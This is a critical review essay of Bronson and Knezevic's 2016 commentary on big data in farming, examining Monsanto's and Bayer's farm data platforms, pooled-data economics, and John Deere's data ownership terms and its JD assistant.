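# Kelly Bronson and Irena Knezevic's "Big Data in food and agriculture" (2016)

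## What the 2016 article argues

"Big Data in food and agriculture" is a five-page commentary that Kelly Bronson and Irena Knezevic wrote for the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2016. It discusses the information that farms now generate, such as soil readings from tractor sensors, what farmers send through phone apps, and what seed companies can learn from their customers' yields. Bronson and Knezevic ask who gains from this information, and they urge people who study data and people who study food to investigate it together. The two companies they discuss most are the American seed and pesticide firm Monsanto (now part of Bayer) and the American machinery maker John Deere.

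Both authors were assistant professors in Canada at the time, Bronson in science and technology studies at St. Thomas University and Knezevic in journalism and communication at Carleton University. Their commentary belongs to a special theme on critical data studies, whose editors, Iliadis and Russo (2016), list food and agriculture alongside policing, finance and epidemiology in *Introducing the Critical Data Studies Special Theme*. The commentary is a research agenda, which limits how much evidence it can provide for its claims. Bronson and Knezevic mention their review of the big data applications then available in farming and food, but they give no method or dataset, so nobody could repeat the review from the article. The fieldwork came afterwards. According to an undated article in The Aquinian, the student newspaper at St. Thomas, Bronson planned to conduct in-depth interviews with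 tool designers and farmers from early 2017.

### From a sensor reading to a recommendation

Bronson and Knezevic use "big data" to mean large sets of information together with the digital tools that collect, pool and analyse them. A century of rainfall records in filing cabinets would not qualify, despite its size, because nobody could quickly check it against a million yield maps.

Critical data studies is research on how people make data, who controls the data and who benefits from them. Kitchin (2025), in *Critical Data Studies*, dates the name to 2014, the year *Big Data & Society* began. Food studies is research on how people produce, sell and eat food, and much of it concerns who holds power in that process. The commentary's main critical term, productivism, comes from food studies and refers to the view of farming as a profit-seeking business that should maximise output through technology.

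Most of the commentary's examples come from precision agriculture, which uses sensors, satellite positioning and software to vary seed, fertiliser or spray within a single field. In rough outline, sensors on a tractor log soil or crop conditions as it crosses the field, and a company pools those readings with readings from other farms, usually after removing the names. The company then uses software to find patterns in the pooled data and sends the farmer advice on when to spray, seed or harvest. Carleton University describes much the same sequence on its page about Bronson and Knezevic's joint research, and Gugganig and Bronson include satellite data as well in *Perspective*, a textbook chapter on digital agriculture. As Kitchin points out, privacy laws generally protect data about individuals, so aggregated data can fall outside them.

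FieldScripts, a Monsanto product, shows where the selling comes in. As Monsanto (2012) described it ahead of the final trials, a farmer would give a seed dealer the boundaries of each field, its yield data and its fertility tests. Monsanto would compare these with its own records of how its seed performed in different environments. It would then return a "prescription", which set how thickly to sow each zone of the field, along with the name of the best corn hybrid to plant there. An iPad app would take the prescription to the tractor, and the planter's control system would carry it out. The hybrids came from DEKALB, Monsanto's own brand, so a farmer who followed the advice bought seed from the firm that gave it. (Bronson and Knezevic call the platform behind FieldScripts "Integrated Field Systems". Monsanto's name for it was Integrated Farming Systems.)

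### Old records and new tools

Bronson and Knezevic acknowledge early on that farmers and governments kept records of harvests long before anyone spoke of big data. Their companion essay, *Food studies scholars can no longer ignore the rise of big data* (Bronson and Knezevic, 2016), published in *Canadian Food Studies* that April, gives more of this history. Canada's agricultural research centres, which date from the early 1900s, kept meticulous records of wheat yields, weather and soil to make wheat production more efficient. In both texts, Bronson and Knezevic argue that what has changed is the volume of information and what computers can do with it. In the companion essay, they add that analysis now takes moments, so a good decision brings benefits quickly, but a bad one can do damage on a scale that no earlier record-keeping made possible. A flaw in a shared seeding model, for example,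 could affect every subscriber, whereas an error in one farmer's notebook would affect only one field. Bronson and Knezevic give no case in which such widespread damage occurred.

Bronson and Knezevic next discuss corporate tools, including Monsanto's Weed ID, a free phone app. Farmers who could not identify a weed sent the details to Monsanto, whose scientists helped to name it. Bronson and Knezevic ask who then owns the information the farmers sent. Bronson went a little further in the newspaper The Aquinian, voicing a "suspicion" that the app was field research for Monsanto, with farmers doing unpaid work that company staff would otherwise do. That is plausible, since a firm that sells weedkiller has an obvious use for information about which weeds are growing where. But Bronson gave the newspaper no evidence of what Monsanto did with the queries, and acknowledged that the company might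 simply have been trying to help.

John Deere gets information directly from its machinery, without the farmer having to send anything. Here Bronson and Knezevic worry about privacy. The article gives two sentences to Climate Corporation, the data firm Monsanto bought in 2013, which is striking given how much of the later argument about farm data focused on it.

### A public tool for comparison

Bronson and Knezevic contrast the company products with the Agroclimate Impact Reporter, which the Canadian government runs. According to Brodhagen (2013), in *Online Tool Allows Canadian Farmers to Report Agroclimate Conditions*, it began in the 1990s to gather information on forage and water supplies for drought monitoring. The survey now opens in the last week of each month from April to October and asks producers how the weather has affected their farms (Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada, *Agroclimate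 Impact Reporter*). Producers need to give only an approximate location. Officials turn the answers into public maps and use them when assessing disaster aid and a tax deferral for livestock owners.

What the farmer gets in return is easy to see here. In Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Citizen Science*, an episode of the department's podcast, the Manitoba rancher Trevor Atchison reckoned that the monthly phone call took no more than ten minutes and expected to need the reports some day, as had happened in that year's drought. Laura Richard, who manages the tool, told the same programme that science had often been "extractive": researchers sent out surveys and the answers disappeared. Richard wanted a relationship in its place. (Both were speaking on the department's own podcast, so neither was likely to complain.)

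The Reporter shows that farm information can flow into a public pool and back to the people who contributed it, but it is a weaker comparison with Monsanto's data collection because the two differ so much in scale. The Western Producer's *Program delves into impact, risks of weather* (2015) reported about 350 volunteers on the Prairies and in British Columbia's Peace River region. Top Crop Manager's *AAFC searching for agroclimate impact reporters* (2016) reported more than 300, each of whom spent two to five minutes a month on the survey. Monsanto boasted of sensors that generated seven gigabytes of data per acre, a figure that Gugganig and Bronson repeat. By the commentary's own definition, the Reporter barely counts as big data. Its success doesn't show whether a public body could run a full farm data platform, meaning an online service that stores a farm's records and returns maps, comparisons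 or advice.

### Seed, and a film about the future

Bronson and Knezevic use genetically modified seed as a precedent for expecting companies to gain more than farmers. In the companion essay, they trace the promise to "make the farm pay", a phrase they take from the food writer Brewster Kneen, from the selling of tractors to engineered seed and now sensors. They accept that many of these technologies improved farmers' lives, but hold that corporate gains in North America have typically been far larger. They cite work from 2003 in which the National Farmers Union compared farm incomes with the profits of big food companies.

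The gap between incomes and profits may well be real, but comparing the two cannot show that technology caused it, and this comparison predates the tools in question. The seed analogy fits the advertising and the small number of powerful sellers, but not the direction in which goods flow. A seed company sells farmers something they cannot make for themselves, whereas farm data start with the farmer. That could strengthen farmers' position, because they have something to withhold, or weaken it, if they hand the data over without noticing.

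The commentary's most detailed analysis is of "Farm Forward", a promotional film by Deere. The company showed it at the 2012 Farm Progress Show, an American farm fair, where its spokesman Barry Nelson told AgWired (2012) that the world's population would grow from seven billion to nine billion and that producers would need new technology to become more efficient. HuffPost described the film, which runs for nearly six minutes, scene by scene. A farmer named Terry Greene pours a coffee before dawn and touches a panel on the hallway wall, and a calm female voice greets him by name. He sits down at a desk that is also a screen, ranks the day's work, answers an alert about a dry field and implements a new "prescription" from his crop adviser. His land first appears after two minutes and thirty-six seconds, with nobody in it.

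Bronson and Knezevic see productivism in the film's image of the farmer as a manager and the farm as a business that adopts each new technology as it arrives. Their larger concern is that such images "normalize hegemonic farming systems" by making one way of farming look like farming itself. Their reading of the film's content is well supported. Nelson's pitch was about output and efficiency, and the trade magazine OEM Off-Highway, in its entry *John Deere* (2012), summed up the film as being about technology to make farmers "more productive".

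In *The Agricultural Data Imaginary* (2023), a study of how the industry pictures data, the media scholar Müller accepts the productivist reading of the film but also reports that farmers disliked it. They felt that it reduced them to office workers who managed information and had lost touch with nature, animals and machines. This suggests that the film had not, at least not yet, made its picture of farming seem normal to them. Deere's 2019 sequel opened with a farmer and his wife outdoors, watching rain fall on their fields, and replaced the futuristic displays with an ordinary tablet. Müller finds the same productivist message in it, with sustainability added. In *Das agro-industrielle Datenimaginäre* (2023), a revised German version of the study, Müller says more bluntly that maximum yield remains the dominant aim. Deere thus changed the look of its film after the first was poorly received,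 but Müller's evidence doesn't establish whether farmers had objected to anything more than the look.

### What the numbers leave out, and when choices harden

Bronson and Knezevic doubt that tools which take in only numbers can capture holistic farming, in which farmers manage the land, the animals and the household as one connected system. The companion essay explains why this might matter beyond the farm. If governments base policy on what the tools measure, they will overlook things that are hard to measure, such as the role of family farms in sustaining rural communities and the benefits of biodiversity on farms. Bronson had made a similar argument about genetically modified crops in Canada, saying that official risk analysis ignored many farmers' social and political concerns because they did not fit its framework.

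Bronson and Knezevic make two claims, which they do not always separate. The first is that some knowledge about farming cannot be put into numbers at all. The second is that the tools now on sale happen to leave such knowledge out because their designers had other users in mind. Later evidence favours the second. Gugganig and Bronson report that most of the image-based tools for spotting crop disease do not suit fields where several crops grow together. They also quote a Prairie farmer, Dan, who explains that satellite steering pays on a large farm because an overlap of two feet on every pass soon adds up. A small farm has much less to save. Bronson co-wrote this later work, so it is not an independent check, but it is more concrete than the 2016 commentary.

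The Agroclimate Impact Reporter counts against the first claim, because its staff sought information that instruments miss. Trevor Hadwen, one of the government's agroclimate specialists, told The Western Producer that rainfall figures always met the reply "so what?", and that the programme wanted each farmer's story, including whether they had to buy extra feed and whether more cattle were dying of disease. A digital tool can collect this kind of information if its builders want it.

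Bronson and Knezevic argue that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when it first appears. After that, according to the companion essay, choices become fixed in equipment, investment, law and habits of thought. This idea is familiar in science and technology studies, and it gives the commentary its urgency. By 2016, some of these choices were already fixed. Monsanto told the public in August 2012 that it had been testing FieldScripts for two years, and it planned a commercial launch for 2014. Deere's film was four years old by the time the commentary appeared. If freedom is greatest when a tool is first introduced, Bronson and Knezevic were writing somewhat after that point for the products they discuss.

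### Assertions, predictions and questions

Bronson and Knezevic assert that farming is going through a digital revolution, that the new tools offer more data and analytical power than the old records, that Deere's film is productivist, and that early choices tend to persist. They support these claims with examples and other scholars' work.

Bronson and Knezevic are more guarded about what they expect to follow. They write that the tools "may" have implications for "relationships of power" between farmers and large corporations. That phrase could cover prices, dependence on a supplier, or who knows more about a field, and since they name no measure for it, it would be hard to say what result would prove them wrong. They are bolder in the companion essay, where they "predict" that big data will perpetuate particular farming systems through the tools' design, use and marketing.

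Most of what remains is questions. The main ones are these:

- Who owns the data that a farmer creates by using an app such as Weed ID?
- Who can get at the data once a company holds them, and does that include the farmer?
- Does the information that Deere's machines gather threaten farmers' privacy?
- Who decides which data the tools collect, and do farmers have any part in it?

Bronson and Knezevic build assumptions into some of their questions. When they ask how advertising images normalise one kind of farming, they take for granted that the images do so. But they leave open the question of who owns farmers' data, so the commentary can't be cited as proof that Monsanto does.

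### The companion essay's concessions

Bronson and Knezevic make the same appeal in both of their 2016 texts, asking data scholars to look at food in the commentary and food scholars to look at data in the *Canadian Food Studies* essay. The texts share examples and much of their reasoning, but the essay is about twice as long and noticeably more favorable to the technology.

Bronson and Knezevic write that big data tools "are not inherently dangerous" and could improve conditions on farms. Weather tracking can help farmers make better decisions, and open databases let them learn from one another. Citing a conversation with a policy officer at the Canadian Federation of Agriculture, they add that insurers can use satellite images to offer farmers cheaper cover, and that apps showing current prices for crops and supplies can protect farmers from overcharging. The essay also describes an app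 that the organisation Farmers of North America was then testing, on which farmers would post what they had paid for fertiliser and pesticides. By pooling this data, farmers would benefit directly as buyers, because sellers could no longer profit from their ignorance of prices.

The essay is less reliable on the state of research. Bronson and Knezevic searched the literature and reported no published critical scholarship on big data and the food system. There may have been none under that name, but social scientists had been criticising precision farming for years, so the gap was partly a difference in terminology. For example, Gugganig and Bronson cite a 1997 article by Wolf and Wood in *Rural Sociology* whose title includes the phrase "commodification of information".

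Despite these concessions, Bronson and Knezevic still mainly expect profit-driven corporate use to exceed, in speed and scale, whatever the tools could do for farmers. They give no figures for what a farmer might save on insurance or what a company earns from farm data, but they suggest looking at John Deere's profit margins as farming goes digital.

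## Monsanto's Climate Corporation and the uses of pooled farm data

In 2012 Monsanto began buying companies that could provide data on what happened in a field after it had sold the seed. It started with Precision Planting, which made high-speed planting equipment with sensors that could transmit data. Bassetti, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Bayer-Monsanto Merger*, put the price at $210 million. (They wrote for groups that opposed the merger, so their list of purchases is more useful than their forecasts.) The largest purchase was Climate Corporation, a start-up that sold weather data and insurance and later ran the farm data platform FieldView.

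Accounts of that deal differ on the year and price. Carbonell (2016), in *The ethics of big data in big agriculture*, gives 2013 and $930 million. Bassetti and colleagues give 2013 and $1 billion, which looks like rounding. Sarah Hackfort, Sarah Marquis and Kelly Bronson give 2014 in *Harvesting value* (2024), a journal article that is also a chapter of Marquis's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Stewardship of the Land* (2024). The year is almost certainly 2013, which Sykuta (2016) also gives in *Big Data in Agriculture*. Sykuta adds that when Monsanto announced the purchase, it thought the market for farm data science could be worth as much as $20 billion.

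In 2014 Climate Corporation bought Solum's soil-analysis division and 640 Labs, which used satellite positioning and mobile devices to collect data on crops and equipment. It bought VitalFields, a European maker of farm software, in 2016 and HydroBio, an irrigation data firm, in 2017. Monsanto meanwhile tried to sell Precision Planting to John Deere, but the US Justice Department sued, arguing that the deal would unite the only two makers of high-speed planters. In 2017 the machinery firm AGCO bought Precision Planting instead, in a deal that included an agreement to share data.

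Bayer completed its takeover of Monsanto in 2018. According to Bassetti and colleagues, Bayer executives had called Climate Corporation a significant reason for the bid. The article Bassetti and colleagues cite for this is headlined "Big data is not a major money spinner for Bayer Cropscience", so Bayer may have valued data more for helping its other businesses than as a business in itself.

### FieldView under Bayer

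FieldView has grown, but it is hard to say by how much because the published figures count different things. Bassetti and colleagues reported 35 million acres of paid use in the United States in 2017. Hackfort, Marquis and Bronson give more than 100,000 registered clients with over 120 million acres in the United States, Canada and Brazil for 2018. Bayer claimed more than 220 million "subscribed acres" worldwide in August 2023. *Climate FieldView*, an unsigned brand profile from April 2026, gives more than 250 million in 23 countries, which is plausible but comes from a weak source.

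Bayer still owns the platform, and its recent changes tie it more closely to seed and machinery. In February 2026 Bayer announced that American farmers could send planting instructions from FieldView directly to John Deere's Operations Center, without carrying them to the tractor on a thumb drive. In a September 2026 release on FoodOnline, *Bayer Advances Combined Seed And Crop Protection Pipeline*, the company presents FieldView as part of the Preceon Smart Corn System, a short variety of corn that it hopes to see on 26 million acres by 2035. Bayer also calls FieldView "more than a sales enablement platform" there, which implies that selling is part of its purpose.

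On its American product page, *Digital Farming's Leading Platform*, Bayer now promises that machine learning and AI can bring "a new level of precision" to farmers' decisions. Monsanto was already using software to find patterns in farm records when it sold FieldScripts.

### What the farmer sent and what came back

Sykuta, an agricultural economist at the University of Missouri, describes the terms on which Monsanto sold its FieldScripts planting prescriptions in about 2015. The company asked for two years of raw yield data and the farmer's plans for the coming season, and offered a choice of two DEKALB hybrids in return. The farmer could preview the instructions with the dealer but had to pay $5 an acre and agree to buy the recommended seed before downloading them. After harvest, the farmer sent in the new yields, which Monsanto could use to improve that field's next prescription and the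 company's general model.

Monsanto therefore had the data before the farmer had decided whether to buy anything. Farmers also got less in return than it might appear, because Monsanto's agreement barred them from using a prescription on fields outside the program or giving it to anyone who might reverse-engineer it. Sykuta points out that a farmer might never have a record of exactly how much seed was planted in each part of a field, only the field's average. A rival adviser would then have less data to use.

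Monsanto's reason for recommending only DEKALB seed was that it knew its own varieties best. This is reasonable, but the method could also handle other firms' varieties once someone supplied the data, since Monsanto agreed to build versions of the tool for seed from another company, WinField. A later FieldView tool, Seed Scripts, drew on much the same information, which AgWired's *Climate FieldView Guarantees Success* (2020) lists as past planting and harvest records, weather, soil, slope and elevation.

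Weed ID, Monsanto's app for identifying weeds, involved a far simpler exchange. One farmer's query is worth almost nothing to a company, but several thousand, if they included locations and dates, could be used to map where each weed was spreading. It is unknown whether Monsanto ever made such a map. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Big Data in Agricultural and Environmental Analysis*, Weersink, Fraser and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about Monsanto's pest records, which they think the company could use to promote its own pesticides and choose research projects. But they cite Bronson and Knezevic for the general concern and repeat the earlier paper's error in naming Monsanto's platform, so their paper is not independent evidence.

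### Why a pool is worth more than its parts

Companies want data from many farms because an average estimated from more fields is more precise. As a hypothetical example, suppose that corn yields vary from field to field with a standard deviation of 20 bushels an acre, and a company wants to estimate the average yield of a certain hybrid. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of fields. It falls from 20/2, or 10 bushels an acre, with 4 fields to 20/63.2, or about 0.3, with 4,000.

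If the hybrid really yields 5 bushels more than its competitor, a farmer with a handful of fields is unlikely to notice. A company with data from 4,000 fields of each, including the farmer's, would almost certainly notice.

Shared weather makes the real gain smaller. The calculation above treats each field as a separate piece of evidence, whereas a drought lowers yields on thousands of fields at once. Suppose that a tenth of the variance comes from weather that all the fields have in common. The standard error is then about 11.4 bushels with 4 fields and can never fall below 6.3, however many fields join the pool. An advantage of about thirty to one has become less than two to one. (Comparing two hybrids in the same season suffers less from this, because a dry summer hurts both. But the company has still seen how they compare in only one summer.)

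Both groups of economists agree that pooling data matters. Weersink and colleagues note that a single farm, with its long production cycle, yields too few observations to build a predictive model. Sykuta argues that data from many farms is worth more than data from many years, since changes in technology soon make old records less useful. This especially helps a large company, because a rival can't catch up just by collecting data for longer.

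The same arithmetic makes it harder for farmers to bargain. If one field drops out of the 4,000, the standard error rises by only about 0.00004 bushels, so the company will not notice if one farmer withholds data. Sykuta therefore expects the price of one farm's data to be close to zero, though large farms, or groups of farms in one region, have more bargaining power than individual users have with Google or Facebook. This is because Monsanto might have had only tens of thousands of farms in its pool, and soils and climates differ from place to place.

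As a remedy, Sykuta suggests that farmers sell their data together. American law exempts farmers from antitrust rules when they market their products jointly, and Sykuta thinks the exemption covers data. One data cooperative, the Grower Information Services Cooperative, first planned to sell farm data to crop insurers and widened its aims after Monsanto bought Climate Corporation. But existing contracts left it unclear what farmers were free to resell, and many local cooperatives were themselves dealers for the big data companies.

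### Carbonell's case for public tools

Carbonell, a film and digital media scholar, published her article on 31 March 2016, around the same time as Bronson and Knezevic's commentary. She is much more direct about Monsanto, arguing that the company had gained a privileged, field-by-field view of "a third or more of the US farmland" and could see what farmers grew, what products they used and how much they earned.

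The fraction is too high. Carbonell's source is a 2014 Climate Corporation press release about 50 million acres, which is about a twentieth of the roughly 900 million acres of American farmland. It is a little under a third of the land under corn and soybeans alone. The press release was also about Climate Basic, the free version of the service, which according to Carbonell offered local weather and soil moisture drawn from government satellites and weather stations. Farmers did not hand over yield data from their combine harvesters by signing up for a forecast, so Monsanto probably had little detailed information about much of the large area covered.

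Carbonell's argument about the contracts is stronger. In late 2014 Climate Corporation told farmers that the data they supplied "remains yours", but the same agreement later made the company sole owner of "Generated Data", meaning whatever its analysis produced from them. The company therefore owns what it learns from all the farmers' records, while each farmer owns only a single record, which the arithmetic above shows is worth little. A Farm Bureau survey that Carbonell cites found that over 81 per cent of farmers believed they still owned their data, while over 82 per cent had no idea what companies would do with it.

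As a remedy, Carbonell proposes that large farm datasets be open to the public, with names removed, and that public bodies pay for analytic tools as good as Climate Corporation's. Carbonell also wants data on things companies have little reason to record, such as the effects of pesticides on bees, and suggests that rice farmers across Asia could pool their observations of the golden apple snail, an invasive pest that can eat most of a field overnight.

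The second part of Carbonell's proposal, a public tool, seems to me the stronger because it could recommend any company's seed, or none. Bayer could also use open data, and combine them with private records of its own seed. Removing names from the data would not stop a land investor from looking for the most productive districts. Carbonell does not estimate what a public tool would cost.

### What the companies allow themselves to do

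Carbonell wrote about one company, and mostly about what it might do, while Hackfort, Marquis and Bronson studied fourteen. These were the big seed and chemical firms (Bayer, Syngenta, Corteva, BASF and the fertiliser maker Yara), the machinery makers (John Deere, CNH, AGCO and Claas), Microsoft and IBM, and three smaller data firms, Farmers Edge, Semios and OneSoil. They read licence agreements, privacy policies, annual reports, sustainability reports and transcripts of calls with investors, and used software to sort the passages by theme. Bronson also co-wrote the 2016 commentary, so the study follows up her own questions rather than testing them independently.

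Hackfort, Marquis and Bronson organise their findings around assetization, which means turning something into property, or a resource that someone controls, in the expectation of future income. Unlike a farmer who sells a tonne of wheat and no longer has it, a company can keep farm data, use them repeatedly, and hold them for purposes it hasn't thought of yet. The researchers identify three strategies that companies use to turn farm data into assets.

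One use of pooled farm data is to make farmers dependent. FieldView Plus normally cost $100 a year, but Bayer waived the fee for farmers who joined BayerPLUS Rewards, a scheme that pays rebates on Bayer's seed and chemicals. The fee is trivial on a thousand-acre farm, where the rebates could come to thousands of dollars, but the waiver suggests that Bayer would rather have the customer and the data than the fee. Bayer also offered "outcome-based" pricing, under which it promised a certain yield, compensated the farmer for any shortfall and took a share of any excess. In an undated sales sheet, Bayer says that FieldView and its companion tool for advisers turn "one-time interactions into durable, outcome-driven partnerships". Semios returned farmers' data on request, but it chose the format and reserved the right to refuse.

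This evidence supports the suspicion that data tools strengthen a company's hold on its customers, but it doesn't show how strong that hold is. Hackfort, Marquis and Bronson did not measure how many farmers tried to leave and failed. Bayer's 2026 link with Deere also makes it easier for farmers to send a planting plan to another company's tractor, but that is different from moving ten years of records to another company's platform.

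Hackfort, Marquis and Bronson have the least evidence for the strategy they call price-setting and data sharing. The fear is that a company that knows how much a field earns could charge its owner more for seed. They "did not find explicit evidence" of companies using farm data to set prices, or selling the data for that purpose. They did find that Bayer had changed its wording. In 2019 FieldView's privacy policy ruled out using any data, pooled or not, to price seed. The 2022 statement ruled out only the use of "personal data" and did not mention farm data.

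In a table the three scholars go further and suggest that the missing promise may mean Bayer is pricing seed this way. I don't think the omission is enough evidence for that. Lawyers narrow promises for many reasons, and the later text comes from Bayer's Canadian website, while the article does not say which country the 2019 policy applied to. The 2022 statement has a more telling detail, which is that Bayer may use personal data to offer a farmer discounts, and so charge that farmer a different price. That may just be an ordinary loyalty offer, but it could also allow what farmers fear.

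Data sharing is better documented, at least in the terms that permit it. Several companies reserve the right to pass on data once they have removed the names, and BASF's terms for one app let it give third parties access "without limitations". The best-known dispute involved Tillable, a start-up that matched landowners with farmers who wanted to rent. After Tillable formed a partnership with Climate Corporation, FieldView users reported unsolicited offers from Tillable to rent land at specific prices, and suspected that it had seen their data. Tillable denied this. The two companies ended the partnership in 2020 after a public outcry. The episode shows that farmers had little trust in the arrangement and were able to end it, but not that anyone misused their data.

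The remaining strategy, which the companies openly acknowledge, is to use farm data to develop and sell products. Bayer's terms let it use farm data for research and development. Its Seed Advisor tool recommends hybrids from Bayer's own collection, and the licence for Raven Slingshot, a product of a CNH subsidiary, allows advertisements targeted at farmers based on the data they have uploaded. This is the best supported of Bronson and Knezevic's suspicions. Companies collect information from farms and use it to sell those farms more of their own products, and FieldScripts was doing so before the commentary appeared. The advice may still be good, but a farmer who sees only Bayer hybrids has no way to tell whether one of them is the right choice for a given field.

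Hackfort, Marquis and Bronson relied on documents, which show what companies allow themselves to do but not whether they do it. They acknowledge this limitation and treat the secrecy itself as a finding, because trade-secret and copyright law keep outsiders from checking the algorithms.

### The economists' reply

Sykuta agrees with the critics that companies could use farm data to charge each customer a different price, and notes that in 2016 the services were too new for anyone to test this. He also agrees that large pools of data could keep new competitors out. Farmers could in principle play one provider off against another, but they tend to be loyal to their dealers, and learning two systems takes time.

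Sykuta disagrees with them about trading. Farmers worry that a firm with live data on planting and harvesting will use it to bet on crop prices. Sykuta thinks they should welcome this. American rules already limit the size of such bets, most strictly near harvest, and a well-informed trader moves prices closer to what the crop will turn out to be worth, which helps farmers decide when to sell. I find this only half convincing. More accurate prices help everyone eventually, but an informed trader makes money from whoever is on the other side of the trade, and that could be a farmer who sold too early and whose own data gave the trader the advantage.

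The economists disagree about how much farmers gain. Sykuta cites US government research in which corn and soybean growers who used precision tools had yields 10 to 14 per cent higher than non-users, worth roughly $95 to $130 an acre on corn at the prices he uses. Those who adopt such tools may well have been better farmers, or had better land, to begin with. Weersink and colleagues are much less optimistic. They explain that near the most profitable rate of fertiliser, using slightly more or less hardly changes profit, so a tool that finds the best rate for each part of a field adds little. Farmers' choices seem consistent with this, as they have widely taken up automatic steering, which saves work immediately, but have been slower to adopt equipment that varies seed or fertiliser across a field.

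If that is right, Bronson and Knezevic's expectation that companies would gain more than farmers could come true without exploitation, simply because the farmer's gain is small. But none of these studies compares the two gains, and the expectation remains untested.

Weersink and colleagues also see a benefit that goes to neither party. By one estimate they cite, large crop farms in North America apply up to 50 per cent more fertiliser than the plants can absorb, and much of the surplus ends up in rivers or in the air as greenhouse gas. Cutting the surplus would benefit people downstream a good deal but the farmer very little, because applying too much loses the farmer almost nothing. A company that sells to farmers therefore has no strong reason to build a tool for the people downstream. Weersink and colleagues also conclude that there is a role for public policy, based on the economics of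 fertiliser rather than on criticism of Monsanto.

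## John Deere and the ownership of tractor data

Bronson and Knezevic wrote in 2016 that the data from John Deere's tractors were "not openly accessible to farmers". This was probably too strong for harvest records. Deere already had a farm data platform, Operations Center, and in November 2014 it had signed a set of industry principles that called for farmers to be able to get their data back, whether to keep a copy or to load it into another company's software, as Construction Equipment reported in *Ag Groups Create Data Privacy Principles*. Signing doesn't prove that farmers could do this in practice, but Deere stated in its answers to Ag Data Transparent, an industry certification scheme it joined in 2018, that customers could download their files from its website at any time.

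The claim is better supported for data about the machines. In its data services statement (2026), Deere separates "operational data", such as yields, routes and the products a farmer applied, from "machine data", such as diagnostic codes, engine hours and location. It tells customers they can see and manage the operational data but can see only "some" of the machine data. If the same was true in 2016, a farmer could get a yield map from the system but not all of the tractor's machine data.

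### Four meanings of ownership

In December 2014 Fortune (2014) asked whether farm data belonged to the farmer, the landowner, the software maker or the manufacturer of the combine. The question is hard to answer partly because "owning" data can mean several different things. Take the yield map that a combine produces as it harvests a field:

- Title would make the map the farmer's legal property, which the farmer could defend against a stranger who copied it.
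- Access would let the farmer open the map and download it.
- Portability would let the farmer move the map to a rival's software, in a format that the software could read.
- Control of the pool would let the farmer decide whether Deere may combine the map with thousands of others, and what it may build from the result.

A farmer can have some of these without the others. Someone who downloads every file may still have no control over the pooled data, and deleting a map from an account does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

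American law leaves most questions about who owns tractor data to the contract a farmer accepts when signing up. A company can copy a yield map without taking it away from the farmer. Berisha, Mooney and colleagues, in *Shared Yet Owned*, a 2026 review of 63 studies, note that the United States and Britain generally do not recognise data as property for this reason. They found no legal framework anywhere that explicitly gives farmers ownership of the non-personal data their machines generate. Privacy law does little to help, since an engine temperature reading is not obviously information about a person.

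Contracts vary from company to company. The agricultural lawyer Todd Janzen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that two similar products might come with very different sets of contracts. A contract also binds only the parties to it. Deere warns customers that it has no control over whether anyone they share data with copies it or passes it on. A tenant farmer may have a further problem, because the landlord can claim an interest in records about the land.

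### What farmers agree to

Some of Deere's terms are fairly generous. Customers can export files and choose which outside companies see their data. Deere also promises to use customers' uploaded planting prescriptions, notes and photographs only to support those customers or to comply with the law. This limit matters because a prescription often contains an independent adviser's work, which a competitor might want to study.

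Other terms leave Deere considerable freedom. It may analyse customers' data to develop new products, and may combine their anonymised data with data from other farms. It may also use the data to tailor its marketing to a farmer's "activity, interests, and location", subject to privacy law and the farmer's preferences. Authorised dealers can receive data for support unless the customer restricts this. Under an earlier Deere policy, which Precision Farming Dealer reprinted, customers had to give permission before Deere shared their data with anyone. The default for dealers now looks looser, although Deere may count the account settings as permission.

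A note at the end contains the term that most limits a farmer's control. John Deere Financial, the group's lending arm, may have rights to machine data under a loan or lease, including the machine's location, condition and use. If the agreement allows it, the lender can keep collecting these data regardless of the farmer's account settings, and can turn the connection back on after the farmer has turned it off. Lenders have an ordinary reason to want to know where their collateral is, but a farmer who buys a tractor on credit may have less control over its data than one who pays cash.

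### The industry's promises

The American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm organisation, led the talks that produced the 2014 principles. Monsanto, Dow and DuPont took part alongside Deere and several growers' associations. The principles state that farmers own information generated on their farms, and require companies to get a farmer's explicit consent before collecting it. Companies also agreed not to sell or disclose a farm's data unless the recipient accepted the same terms the farmer had been offered. But this rule covers only "non-aggregated" data, so it stops applying once a company has pooled the records.

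More than 37 companies quickly signed the pledge. Many failed to live up to it, according to Precision Farming Dealer, which does not name them. The Ag Data Transparent scheme was meant to make the promises easier to check. A company answers ten questions about its contracts, and farmers can read the answers. More than 40 companies have earned the scheme's certificate, and John Deere was the first equipment manufacturer to earn it.

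The certificate shows only that a company has disclosed its terms, and farmers still have to judge whether those terms are any good. Deere kept its certificate even though it answered no to two questions about its agreements. The first was whether the agreements address who owns data after a farmer transfers the data to Deere. Deere explained that ownership can be "complicated and unclear" and that control matters more. The second was whether the agreements cover what happens to the data if another company buys Deere. The 2026 statement does address this, and lets Deere transfer data as part of a sale of business assets.

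On 1 September 2026 Deere published its own ten-point Farmer Data Commitment. In the press release (John Deere, 2026), the company said farmers' data "belongs to them", which goes further than its earlier answer. The ten principles, in John Deere's *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call*, begin with "You control your farm data" and mention neither ownership nor belonging.

Several of the principles are specific enough to test. Deere promises not to sell farm data or use it to trade or speculate in crops, which addresses the fear about commodity markets that Sykuta discussed. It also promises that farmers can choose which third parties receive their data and can stop sharing it with them at any time, but the principles contain no such promise about the data that goes to Deere itself.

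Other principles are much vaguer. Farmers "should receive clear value", but Deere does not define value or offer a remedy if they receive none. Deere also promises to use farm data only as its agreements and policies describe. To find out what that permits, a farmer has to go back to the data statement, with its clauses on pooling, marketing and lending.

### What JD does

Deere issued the commitment together with JD, an AI assistant in Operations Center that answers typed questions about a farm. The Packer lists some questions Deere suggests, such as how fuel use during tillage compared with the previous three years and which sprayer operator covers the most acres per hour. *Deere launches Into AI Race With 'JD'* (Reichenberger, 2026) reports that JD can draw on planting records, combine yields, maps of weeds detected by sprayer cameras, fuel and wear data, and old owner's manuals. JD can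 also use data from other manufacturers' machines if the farmer has loaded them into Operations Center.

JD runs on a large language model, but Deere declined to identify the model or its supplier. At the launch, someone asked why a field had more weeds than usual, and JD used several years of the field's records to produce five possible explanations. For now JD can only analyse, but Deere would like later versions to draw up work plans and field boundaries when asked.

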